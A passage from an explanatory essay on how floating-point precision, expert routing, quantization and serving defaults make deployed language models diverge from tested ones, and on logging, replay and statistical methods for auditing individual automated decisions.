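In some models, a router scores a set of sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few that score best. This can turn a tiny numerical difference into a large one. If the lowest-scoring expert chosen and the highest-scoring one rejected have nearly equal scores, rounding can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights even though the stored weights have not changed. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took answers that one program had generated for 2,048 mathematics problems and ran the same tokens through a second program. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. When the researchers made the second program use the first program's routing choices, the gap between the two programs' probabilities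 fell by half, to nearly the level of a model without experts. Routing therefore seems to account for most of the extra gap in models with experts.

### From one token to a different text

Under greedy decoding, a shift in the logits changes the text only if it changes which token ranks first, which can happen only when the top two are close. Yuan and colleagues show this in two runs of the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the decoder chose "have" instead.

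Every later token depends on the text so far, so two runs that differ by one word soon differ by whole sentences. Longer texts contain more near-ties, which makes models that write out long reasoning before they answer especially likely to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran one such model in 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, the answers to more than 90% of the mathematics problems diverged at some point, often early, compared with only 2.2% in FP32, where they usually diverged late.

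Two texts can diverge and still reach the same conclusion. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the outputs first diverged over Feynman's birthplace, which some gave as Queens and others as New York City. Both are true, since Queens is in New York City. A model that writes only "eligible" or "not eligible" has few tokens that could differ, but a change in the deciding token reverses the outcome.

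Logging the random draw doesn't remove the problem for a model that samples. In the invented benefits case, logits of 1.2 and 1.0 gave refusal a probability of 55.0%. If rounding narrows the gap between the logits from 0.20 to 0.18, that probability falls to 54.5%. Almost every draw still gives the same label, but a draw of 0.547 now gives "eligible" instead of a refusal.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

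The configurations described so far all worked as their makers intended. But in August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults on some of Anthropic's servers made answers from its Claude models worse for some users, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google and aims for equal quality on all of them.

The first fault was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer input limit. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to stay there. The second fault was a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally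 caused tokens that made no sense in context to get a high probability, and some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third fault began with a mismatch between number formats. Before Claude draws a token, the software narrows the candidates down to the most probable ones. The models computed these probabilities in BF16, but the relevant part of a TPU natively works in FP32, and the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, could move some steps to FP32 to make them faster. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then run at different precision. For example, FP32 ranks a token with probability 0.2504 above one with 0.2501, while BF16 stores both as 0.25. When the steps disagreed, the software sometimes dropped the most probable token from the candidates. Anthropic noticed this at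 temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround.

In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before or after it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It went back to the earlier code, then switched to an exact method and standardised some further operations on FP32.

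Ordinary rounding can swap two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, but this bug could discard the model's most probable token. An explanation based on the intended model might therefore have had nothing to do with the answer a user received. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared. Anthropic suspected that the third fault affected Sonnet 4 but couldn't reproduce it there, even after a long investigation.

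### Changes that are not numerical

An ordinary setting, as well as rounding, may make a served model behave differently from the tested one. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights on the same GPU in a reference program and five popular serving programs, one request at a time and at temperature 0. One model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems in the reference program and 61.9% in the serving program where it did worst. They traced such differences partly to numerical drift and partly to default settings, such as how a program adjusts the logits before it picks a token. An operator can fix the defaults by changing settings, but this doesn't remove the drift, which remains as long as the arithmetic differs.

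Changes to the model's input, such as a new system prompt or a different retrieved document, can also alter the authority's labels while the weights and the arithmetic stay the same.

The served model may also lack a part that the tested one had, such as an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that specialises a general model for one task. The language model that Apple lets outside developers use on its devices is a general base model, while the results in Apple's technical report are for versions with task-specific adapters that developers can't get. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) found that the base model refused to summarise 18% of a set of harmless texts. They don't dispute Apple's figures, which are for the versions with adapters.

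Steering is harder to detect because an operator can add numbers to a model's internal values during the pass, or to its logits afterwards, without changing the weights or the prompt. If the authority's software added 0.3 to the logit for "not eligible", the probability of a refusal in the invented case would rise from 55% to 62%. Camargo (2026) notes in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that some text generators already watermark their output by adjusting token probabilities in a similar way. His more troubling cases, such as a company that pays to have an assistant favour its products, are hypothetical.

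Camargo also gives a short proof that outputs alone can't reveal such steering. If a model gives the possible tokens probabilities P and the operator wants probabilities Q, adding log(Q/P) to each token's logit produces exactly Q, provided the temperature is 1 and the model already gave every wanted token some chance. A model with Q built into its weights would produce the same outputs without steering, so a tester couldn't tell the two apart with any number of questions. The proof applies only to people who see only the outputs, such as the refused applicant. The authority, or a regulator with access to the serving system, can look for the added step in the code.

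## How often the difference changes an individual decision

A difference in score changes an individual decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. Suppose the serving model's arithmetic lowers every fraud score by 0.02, and the threshold for an investigation is again 0.60. A case that scored 0.61 on the evaluated model now scores 0.59 and is not investigated, while one that scored 0.95 now scores 0.93 and is still investigated.

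Call the evaluated model's score s, the threshold t and the numerical error d, so that the serving model's score is s + d. As Zhang and Chu set out, the decision changes if s is at or above t and s + d is below it, or the other way round. Either way, the error has to cover the whole distance between the score and the threshold:

|s − t| ≤ |d|

An error changes the decision only if it is larger than the case's distance from the threshold and points towards the threshold. For example, if a case scores 0.61 and is already above the threshold, an error of +0.02 does not change the decision.

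The number of decisions that change therefore depends on the size and direction of the errors and on how many applicants score near the threshold. Suppose 60 of 10,000 applicants score within 0.03 of the threshold, half of them on each side, and every error is 0.03 in size. If errors raise and lower scores equally often, about half of the 60 cross the threshold, so about 30 decisions change, some in each direction. If 120 applicants score within the same band, about 60 decisions change. If there are 60 applicants in the band but every error raises the score, the 30 just below the threshold all get in and nobody drops out, so the model selects 30 more people.

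Under greedy decoding, the threshold for changing a language model's choice is a tie between two tokens. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition: another token takes the lead only if its logit gains more on the leader's than the original gap between them, or margin. An error that raises both logits equally does not change which token leads. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) derives an estimate of the share of tokens that change. It is roughly the density of margins near zero times half the average shift in the margin, because only half of the shifts go towards a tie.

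In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 token choices by a very small model when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, all among the 4.3% where the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. In FP32, it changed none. Larger logit shifts can change more choices. Of the changes Wu and Xu tested, switching the attention kernel in BF16 moved the logits most, and it changed the first token on 8.0% of prompts.

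BF16 is also so coarse that two logits can be exactly equal. The software then picks one by a fixed rule, and nothing in the prompt explains the choice. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on 100 mathematics problems and found that a small model's answers differed on 59. In 30 of those, the two leading tokens were exactly tied at the point where the answers diverged.

### A close case at the benefits authority

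Suppose the benefits applicant's case is closer than before. On the evaluated model, the logit for "eligible" is 0.04 above the logit for "not eligible", so the probability of "eligible" is 0.510 at temperature 1. On the serving model, the margin is −0.03 and the probability is 0.4925. The margin crosses the threshold because the error of −0.07 is towards the threshold and larger than the original distance of 0.04.

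If the authority always takes the more probable label, she is eligible under the evaluated model but refused under the serving model. An official who re-ran her form on the evaluated model to learn why she was refused would get an approval instead of the refusal they needed to explain.

If the authority samples the label, the same error rarely changes it. A draw below 0.4900 gives a refusal on the evaluated model, and a draw below 0.5075 gives one on the serving model. The labels differ only when the draw falls between those two numbers, which happens 1.75% of the time. Two fresh draws on the same model would disagree about half the time, so a new draw changes the label almost 30 times as often as the arithmetic does.

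The comparison assumes that both runs use the same random number. Many serving programs instead add a random number to each logit and take the highest total, but with two labels the chance of a different result is still 1.75%. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking a provider's outputs, reports that over 98% of tokens matched when the provider and the checker used the same seed.

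### What Zhang and Chu measured

Zhang and Chu looked for such changes in public records of people, covering income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission within 30 days. They tested a logistic regression, a small neural network, a set of decision trees and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They later added Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion. They gave the language models each record as text, followed by a question, and took the score from the logits of two answer words such as YES and NO, much as in the invented benefits case. The hardware included three generations of NVIDIA GPU, one AMD GPU and an Apple M5 Max. Zhang and Chu fixed every threshold before they scored the test records.

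Some of Zhang and Chu's comparisons changed only the arithmetic and kept the stored weights byte-identical, so the arithmetic must have caused any changed decision. Others used reduced-precision set-ups like those companies deploy. These can also round the weights or use different software, so Zhang and Chu attribute the effects to the whole set-up. The table gives the changes for the two language models. The reference was 64-bit arithmetic for the smaller model and strict FP32, which computes every product in full 32-bit precision, for the larger one.

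| Set-up | 4B model, decisions changed out of 204,204 | 24B model, decisions changed out of 89,133 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32 | 0 | reference |
| TF32 on an H100 GPU | 41 | 23 |
| TF32 on an RTX 4090 GPU | 39 | not run |
| BF16, same software | 586 | 580 |
| BF16 in vLLM | 448 | 479 |
| FP8 (8-bit) in vLLM | 3,654 | 3,059 |

Strict FP32 changed none of the smaller model's decisions on any of three GPUs, and repeated runs of each set-up gave the same decisions. The other changes in that column therefore come from differences between the set-ups rather than random variation between runs.

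TF32 changed about one decision in 5,000. A small margin made a record vulnerable, and no record with a margin above 0.082 changed. Of the 58 records whose decisions changed, 22 changed on both NVIDIA chips and 36 on only one. If each chip had changed records at random from among those with similar margins, about 14 would have changed on both. Which of the vulnerable records changed therefore depended largely on the chip and its software.

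In 8-bit, a large margin no longer guarantees that a decision will stay the same. FP8 changed 1.8% of the smaller model's decisions, including one with a margin of more than 8 logits. The rate was highest for hospital readmission, at 4.1%, but the model was close to guessing on that task, so the figure is weak evidence of how often FP8 would change a useful hospital tool's decisions.

Zhang and Chu also retrained their small neural network with a different random seed, which changed between 3.4% and 8.0% of its decisions, depending on the task. Differences in arithmetic alone changed at most 31 of that network's decisions on any task. So the decision about an applicant near the threshold depends far more on which training run the developer happened to keep than on how the chip rounds.

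Those 31 changes came from an Apple chip whose default arithmetic cuts off digits instead of rounding them. All 31 went in the same direction, and 27 of the people affected were men, although men made up only 54% of the people just below the threshold. Zhang and Chu present this as an illustration of how one-sided error works, not as evidence of discrimination.

### An audit that changed its result

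The most striking change was in the 24B model's predictions of which of 20,000 people were employed. The model predicted that 44.7% were employed when run in strict FP32, and 54.4% when run in FP8. Of the 2,156 predictions that changed, 2,044 went from not employed to employed. FP8 raised 84% of the margins, and the average change was +0.41 logits, so the errors didn't cancel out. Most of the rise appeared between BF16 and FP8 within the same serving program, which suggests that the 8-bit format, rather than the program, was the main cause.

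Zhang and Chu audited these predictions for differences between men and women, allowing a gap of up to 0.05. The first test measured the gap in selection rates. The second measured the gap in the share of employed people the model correctly selected and the gap in the share of people without jobs it wrongly selected, and used the larger of the two. The strict FP32 predictions failed both tests, with gaps of 0.0567 and 0.0515, while the FP8 predictions passed both, with gaps of 0.0417 and 0.0394.

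Zhang and Chu warn against concluding that FP8 is fairer. When they made each set-up select the same number of people, FP8's gap in selection rates was 0.0541, a fail, so it had passed the first test by selecting more people. It still passed the second test, at 0.0481, but the 95% interval for the difference from strict FP32 included zero. Strict FP32 had failed both tests, but another sample of people could have turned either fail into a pass with no change in the arithmetic, because the intervals for its two gaps were 0.043 to 0.070 and 0.033 to 0.070. When Zhang and Chu weighted the records to represent California's population, strict FP32 passed the second test.

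In the tests Zhang and Chu had planned in advance, changes to arithmetic alone altered no audit result for any model. With the population weights, one result changed. Its gap had been 0.04999, just under the tolerance of 0.05, which Zhang and Chu chose themselves and which has no legal force. No set-up of either kind changed a result under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment regulation that compares groups' selection rates. A stable audit does not show that any one person's decision is stable, however, because individual decisions changed in set-ups where every audit result stayed the same.

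### Compressed models

Developers usually report a quantized model's accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual answers change. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a model that scores 75% before and after quantization, while 15% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), earlier work by Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization does the most damage where the original model was already unsure, as the flip condition predicts.

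Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals. The share of tokens that changed was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' token probabilities. The median ratio of the share to the total variation was 1.05. An operator that measures total variation can therefore estimate how many token choices changed, but not which ones.

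*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) studied single decisions that resemble the benefits label. Eleven models of 7 to 72 billion parameters accepted or rejected 2,500 findings and answers drawn from patients' notes. With weights rounded to 8 bits, 97.8% to 99.5% of decisions in the test half matched those of the 16-bit original. At 4 bits, agreement depended heavily on the model and the rounding method.

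In Lazem and Teahan's remedy, the compressed model decides the clear cases and the original model decides those with a small margin. They first set the cut-off so that at most 5% of the compressed model's decisions would differ from the original's. One model met that limit overall, yet 17.4% of its rejections differed. They then set separate cut-offs for acceptances and rejections, and for three models they sent every rejection to the original. A benefits authority could likewise report 98% agreement between its two copies when agreement is much lower among refusals, which are the decisions people ask about.

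### Long answers

The chance that an answer diverges grows with its length. At Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's rate of 0.19% per token, half of all answers would diverge within about 365 tokens if tokens were independent. The rate is higher between BF16 and FP16. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that, for two models with 8 billion parameters, the first token differed between the two formats in 2.85% of cases, and the outputs had diverged by the twentieth token in 29.7%.

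Yuan and colleagues also measured the effect on scores by giving 30 competition problems to a reasoning model and an ordinary model of similar size in their 12 combinations of chips and batch sizes. In BF16, the reasoning model's score had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. For the ordinary model, the figures were under 2 points and about 200 tokens. When they sampled 64 answers per problem and averaged the scores, the reasoning model's standard deviation across six set-ups was only 0.4 points. Averaging gives a more reliable measure of how good a model is, but it doesn't make the single answer an applicant receives any more consistent.

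How often a change in wording also changes the result depends on the task and the model. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, a small model wrote identical code in BF16 and FP16 for only 26.2% of programming problems, but the two versions passed or failed together on 97.6%. The same model was less consistent in mathematics. Out of 100 problems, it solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, although its total score differed by only one point. A different model solved about two thirds of the problems, and its answers changed between right and wrong on only 2%.

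Automatic scoring can also miscount a change in wording as a change in decision. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested whether batching changes a model's decision to decline an unsafe request. Software counted changes in 0.51% of cases, but a manual review of 63 suspected changes confirmed only 17, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%.

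The effect is largest for agents, models that work through a task by calling tools, because one changed token in a command changes what the tool returns and everything the model reads afterwards. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared runs that reused stored calculations for earlier text with runs that computed them afresh. For one model, the two diverged in 37.4% of tasks at 16 bits and 82.5% at 4 bits. Most of the increase came from larger shifts in the margin, which grew almost fivefold from 16 bits down to 3, while near-ties became only about 1.2 times as common.

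### When the mismatch undermines an explanation

Someone who explains a refusal by testing the evaluated model needs that model to refuse too. For a label chosen without sampling, an operator can check this by running a set of ordinary cases through both copies and comparing how far the margins shift with the size of the applicant's margin. If her margin is 3 logits and the shifts rarely exceed 0.1, the mismatch is irrelevant to her result. Most single-label decisions in 16-bit arithmetic should pass this check, since BF16 left more than 99% of decisions unchanged in both of the language models Zhang and Chu tested.

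If the margin is smaller than the typical shift, tests on the evaluated model may explain the wrong result, as in the close benefits case. The applicant's savings and address may still explain why her score was near the threshold, but they don't explain why she was refused. A truthful answer would be that her case was borderline and the arithmetic decided the result. If the authority samples its labels, this hardly matters, because the explanation gives odds, and 51 to 49 is nearly the same as 49 to 51.

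When a model reasons at length before giving a label, a wide margin at the final label does not guarantee that a re-run will reproduce the original reasoning or label. The re-run may diverge hundreds of tokens earlier and reach the same label, or a different one, through different text. The investigator therefore has to work from the serving model's original text.

Margins on the evaluated model are also weak evidence of what the serving model would decide when the serving model runs in 8 bits or fewer, because the errors can be large and can be biased in one direction. Tests then have to use the serving set-up. They also have to use it to account for software faults such as Anthropic's in 2025, which could discard the most probable token even when its margin was wide.

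## Recording, replaying and verifying what ran

Nobody can test the set-up that refused the benefits applicant unless the authority can recreate it. The authority can do that only if someone saved the necessary information at the time. Most of this information takes up little space, but the authority may hold only part of it and its software supplier the rest.

### What a replayable record contains

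The record starts with the exact tokens the model received, including the applicant's form, the system prompt, the retrieved rules and any notes from earlier sessions. It needs to include the text of each retrieved document, not just a link, because someone may edit the document later. It also needs the reply from any tool the model called, since a database may hold different data by the time an investigator queries it.

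For a sampled output, the operator also needs the temperature and other sampling settings, the seed, and the version of the decoder that used the seed to choose the output. It should also log every adjustment its software made to the logits or internal values. Otherwise the record would omit the hidden steering that Camargo describes, and a replay without that steering could give a different label.

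In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified serving software on rented NVIDIA chips to find out what must match for a repeat run's arithmetic to agree to the last bit. The requirements are the same type of chip, the same weights in the format the server used, the same split of the model across chips, the same versions of all the software, and the same batch size at each step. With these fixed, chips of the same type in two companies' data centres gave identical results. Updating NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, but updating it from 11.8 to 12.1 shifted one model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

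Recording the batch size adds only one whole number per step. In Cankaya's experiments, the number of other requests in the batch could change a result, but their contents never did. If the server reads new prompts and continues existing answers in the same pass, the record also needs the length and status of each request. If the software sets one 8-bit scale for the whole batch, the contents do matter, and an exact replay would require the other requests, including other people's data. Replaying a request from a batch-invariant server requires no batch information.

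No record can capture thread timing, but Cankaya found that it affected only some models with weights stored as small whole numbers. For one of those models, using a different kernel made the results repeatable.

An operator can also check that the chip used the number format recorded in the log. Before any scoring in their arithmetic-only tests, Zhang and Chu multiplied a test matrix and compared the result with a 64-bit calculation, which showed whether an NVIDIA chip was using strict FP32 or the coarser TF32. An operator could run the same check when it starts a server and save the result.

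Exact replays have succeeded. Patodiya repeated 225 answers from 15 models on a second computer with the same type of GPU, the same build of the serving program and the same order of tasks, and every answer matched byte for byte. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. For a 4,000-token text, it reproduced all 71 million values that Cankaya captured from one attention block of a small model. An investigator may therefore be able to replay an output after the operator has scrapped the chips, although the program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models or other manufacturers' hardware.

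### Three grades of replay

A replay can match the original run more or less closely, and the closeness limits what an investigator may claim.

| Grade of replay | What matches | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Every logit, to the last digit | This is the computation that produced the output, so its internal values are the original ones |
| Same tokens | The text, while the logits differ slightly | A close copy of the serving model gives this output for this input |
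| Same distribution | How often each output occurs over many runs | The set-up gives this output with roughly these odds |

A replay can produce the same text as the original run without matching it bit for bit. If the applicant's margin is 3 logits, many slightly different set-ups will produce the same refusal. To establish that the bits match, the investigator needs a number from the original run. Cankaya suggests a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the data changes, taken from an internal value in the last layer at the last token. Nearly everything the model computed earlier feeds into that value, so the investigator can use one hash to check the whole run.

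The same tokens are enough to answer most of the applicant's questions. An official can change the applicant's savings on the form and see whether the label changes, as long as her margin is much larger than the numerical differences.

An investigator can also give a copy of the model the original text, including the answer, and compute the logits at every position in one pass. This is faster than generating the answer again, and it prevents one changed word from altering the rest of the text. But the text matches only because the investigator supplied it, so the match doesn't show that the copy would have written the same answer. The investigator still has to check that the copy would have chosen each recorded token, or come very close to choosing it.

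If the authority has lost the seed, it can only estimate the probability of a refusal. If 550 of 1,000 runs end in a refusal, that probability is about 55%, give or take 3 percentage points, but the authority can't recover the random draw that decided the applicant's case.

"Replay" has another meaning for agents. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that records every reply from the model and the tools, then feeds those replies back instead of calling the model and tools again. This reconstructs what the agent did, and in strict mode it exposes any step that depended on something outside the log, such as the clock. It can't show what the model would have done with a different input, because the model doesn't run during replay.

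Part of the authority's answer needs no new run either. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an organisation can trace a result without repeating the model's exact execution if it keeps the links between the input, the documents involved, the check that accepted the output and the resulting decision. For example, the authority could show that an official opened the file, saw the label and confirmed it a few seconds later. This record would describe the system's role in the procedure, which Article 86 of the AI Act requires, but wouldn't identify which facts on the form produced the label.

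### Why nobody stores every internal value

An operator could try to avoid replay by saving everything the model computes. Cankaya calls this infeasible, and the figures from the attention test show why. The model has 36 attention blocks, so at 71 million values per block and two bytes per value, one 4,000-token text produces

71,000,000 × 36 × 2 bytes ≈ 5.1 gigabytes.

The estimate covers only the attention blocks of a model with 4 billion parameters, and the largest models would need far more. The tokens take up 16 kilobytes at four bytes each. A service that handled a million such texts a day would need to store about 5 petabytes daily. An authority that makes a thousand decisions a year could fit the values on one large disk, but with a good record it can instead recompute them whenever someone asks.

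Saving the logits is a sensible compromise. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *IMMACULATE* that logging the data needed to reproduce each choice of token or expert takes about one kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models. For a one-word label, the two competing logits take up eight bytes, and an investigator can use the margin between them to judge whether a close copy is enough or an exact replay is needed.

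### Deterministic serving and its price

The serving programs vLLM and SGLang both offer batch-invariant modes, based on an approach Thinking Machines demonstrated in 2025. The slowdown depends heavily on the load. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times the standard time per token, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times.

One request that requires deterministic output can slow every request in its batch. When *LLM-42* (2026) added one such request to ten that didn't require determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower deterministic kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

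Newer methods cause much less slowdown. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix only the few values that determine which kernel the software uses, so their method adds little delay. *BlockLock* instead fixes the shape of the batch, and it increased response times by 5.4% to 6.9% on average for two models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Both methods require the deployment to stay the same, so the operator has to record the fixed values or the batch shape along with everything else.

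By late 2026, performance overhead is a weak excuse for being unable to repeat a consequential decision. An operator that won't accept even a 5% slowdown can log batch sizes and recreate the batch for the rare request that someone disputes.

### What operators keep

The AI Act's logging rules, which the EU has postponed to December 2027, don't require a record of this kind. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 12 sets minimum log contents, such as the input data that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention seeds, number formats or batch sizes. A benefits system could therefore comply and still leave no record that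 anyone could replay. An applicant who asked about a decision seven months later might also find that the authority had lawfully deleted the log.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a fuller list of records for investigating harmful incidents. Developers and deployers would keep the system and user prompts, material from outside sources, the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and the inputs and outputs of the software around it. They would also keep change logs, the model version, the temperature and the seed. For each tool, they would record its version, its errors and its state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Keeping the full reasoning matters because investigators of one 2026 incident at first saw only summaries of it.

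This list works well for establishing what the model read and did, and often for reproducing the same tokens. It isn't enough to reproduce the computation bit for bit. Ezell and colleagues say a reconstruction may need the original runtime environment, but they don't list the chip, the number formats or the batch size.

Providers' promises to delete data are a more common obstacle than missing technical detail. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the provider stored nothing by default, unless the law required it. Such promises protect people, since a benefits log contains their income and perhaps their illnesses. But an applicant who appeals after six weeks may find that the provider's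 copy is gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation begins. When the authority refuses a claim, it could also keep its own copy until the deadline for an appeal passes.

If the authority rents the model, its record will have gaps. It has its prompt, the documents it supplied and the answer, but the provider has any hidden instructions, the weights and the details of the hardware. The provider may also withdraw the model before the appeal is heard. If that happens, even a complete log cannot be used to replay the run unless the provider has kept the weights and the software that ran them.

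Some providers give customers a little numerical evidence by returning the log probabilities of tokens, from which a customer can compute the margin between the two labels. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven of eleven services could return them in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek gave them for up to 20 candidates per position and others for five or one, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock gave none.

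### Checking from outside which model answered

The provider supplies the model name on a response, and a customer may want to check it because the provider can save money by running a smaller or more heavily quantized model under the same name. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models' answers usually gave the right family and developer but not the size or quantization, and that a system prompt could make a model identify itself as a different one.

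Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data could come from the same source. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and then compares the two piles of answers. The similarity k of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If R stands for answers from the trusted copy and A for answers from the service, the distance is

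average k(R, R′) + average k(A, A′) − 2 × average k(R, A).

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 9 positions on average, two answers from the service also agree at 9, and an answer from the copy agrees with one from the service at only 6. The distance is 9 + 9 − 2 × 6 = 6. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the customer concludes that the sources differ.

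With about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantization and watermarking with a median power of 77.4%, which means it caught a typical change about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling FP16 from full precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024. Each test cost less than $1, and 11 services differed from the weights Meta had published. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, only one or two would be flagged if all 31 were running the published weights. Some of the 11 were further from those weights than a completely different model would have been.

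Cai and colleagues got worse results when they imitated a provider that wants to avoid detection. For smaller models, the same kind of test detected 8-bit quantization less than 20% of the time. Part of the gap may be because they estimated chance differences by shuffling, which Gao and colleagues warn can reduce power. The test worked better on larger models, but it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized copy. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than guessing at telling the model from its quantized versions, and quantization barely changed benchmark scores. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

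An exact comparison has the opposite problem, because it wrongly flags honest providers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with greedy decoding, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model. Log probabilities are a stronger signal if the provider supplies them and the customer has the weights.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses very short answers instead. It repeatedly asks a model for things like a random number between 1 and 100 and compares how often each answer comes up, because different models favour different numbers. Each question takes little computation, but the method still requires many answers. For a closed model, whose weights customers don't have, *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, notes that statistical tests can only show whether the service has changed, by comparing its answers with its own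 past answers.

These tests measure how a service behaves over many requests at the time of the test, so they cannot show the applicant which model produced her refusal. If the provider sent her form to a cheaper model during a busy hour in June, a test that the service passed in September would not reveal it.

### Spot checks with the provider's help

A provider that cooperates can offer stronger evidence. Karvonen and colleagues fix the random seed, so that the checker knows the random number the decoder added to each logit. The checker passes the provider's text through a trusted copy and picks its own token v at each position. If the provider reported token c, the score is

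(logit of v + T × noise of v) − (logit of c + T × noise of c).

The score is zero if the tokens match. Suppose the checker's totals are 1.30 for "eligible" and 1.25 for "not eligible", but the provider reported "not eligible". Rounding could easily explain this gap of 0.05, but it could not plausibly explain a gap of 3.

Averaged over 300 tokens, these scores almost perfectly separated a model with 4-bit weights from one run as claimed. Detecting an 8-bit cache took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, the average score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the checker had to accept two types of GPU as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a slightly wrong set-up often produces more than 95% of the same tokens as the right one. A one-word label therefore gives the checker almost no evidence about which set-up produced it.

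A model's internal values reveal more per token. When the provider also supplied a compressed fingerprint of them, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But the fingerprint shows only that the claimed model could have processed the text, not that it generated the text. Anyone checking the fingerprint also needs the weights and the full prompt, which a closed model's customers don't have.

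Guo and colleagues' method lets the provider keep its weights secret. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a code that keeps it from later swapping the model undetected. With every answer, it also commits to the logits used to choose each token. An auditor poses as an ordinary user and afterwards demands proofs for some of the answers. Protected hardware then recomputes each of those answers in full precision and measures how far the logged logits are from the correct ones. Producing a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, but so few proofs are needed that the provider loses only about 1% of its throughput.

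The system is good at catching habitual cheating but poor at judging a single answer. It flagged between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from an 8-bit version, depending on the model and the questions. Guo and colleagues extrapolated a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 from tests on only thousands of honest answers, none of which were flagged. With 3,000 audits a day, a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests would almost certainly be caught within a month. But the applicant's refusal could come from an undeclared 8-bit model and still pass about 90% of the time or more.

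Exact replay makes each check more decisive, because any difference in the bits counts as a failure. By Cankaya's calculation, if a provider misreports a fraction p of its records and an inspector checks k at random, the chance of catching at least one misreported record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, that is 96%. Random sampling works well for a regulator that wants to know whether a provider keeps honest logs overall. In a dispute over one refusal, the inspector should replay the record of that refusal.

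### Proofs for a single answer

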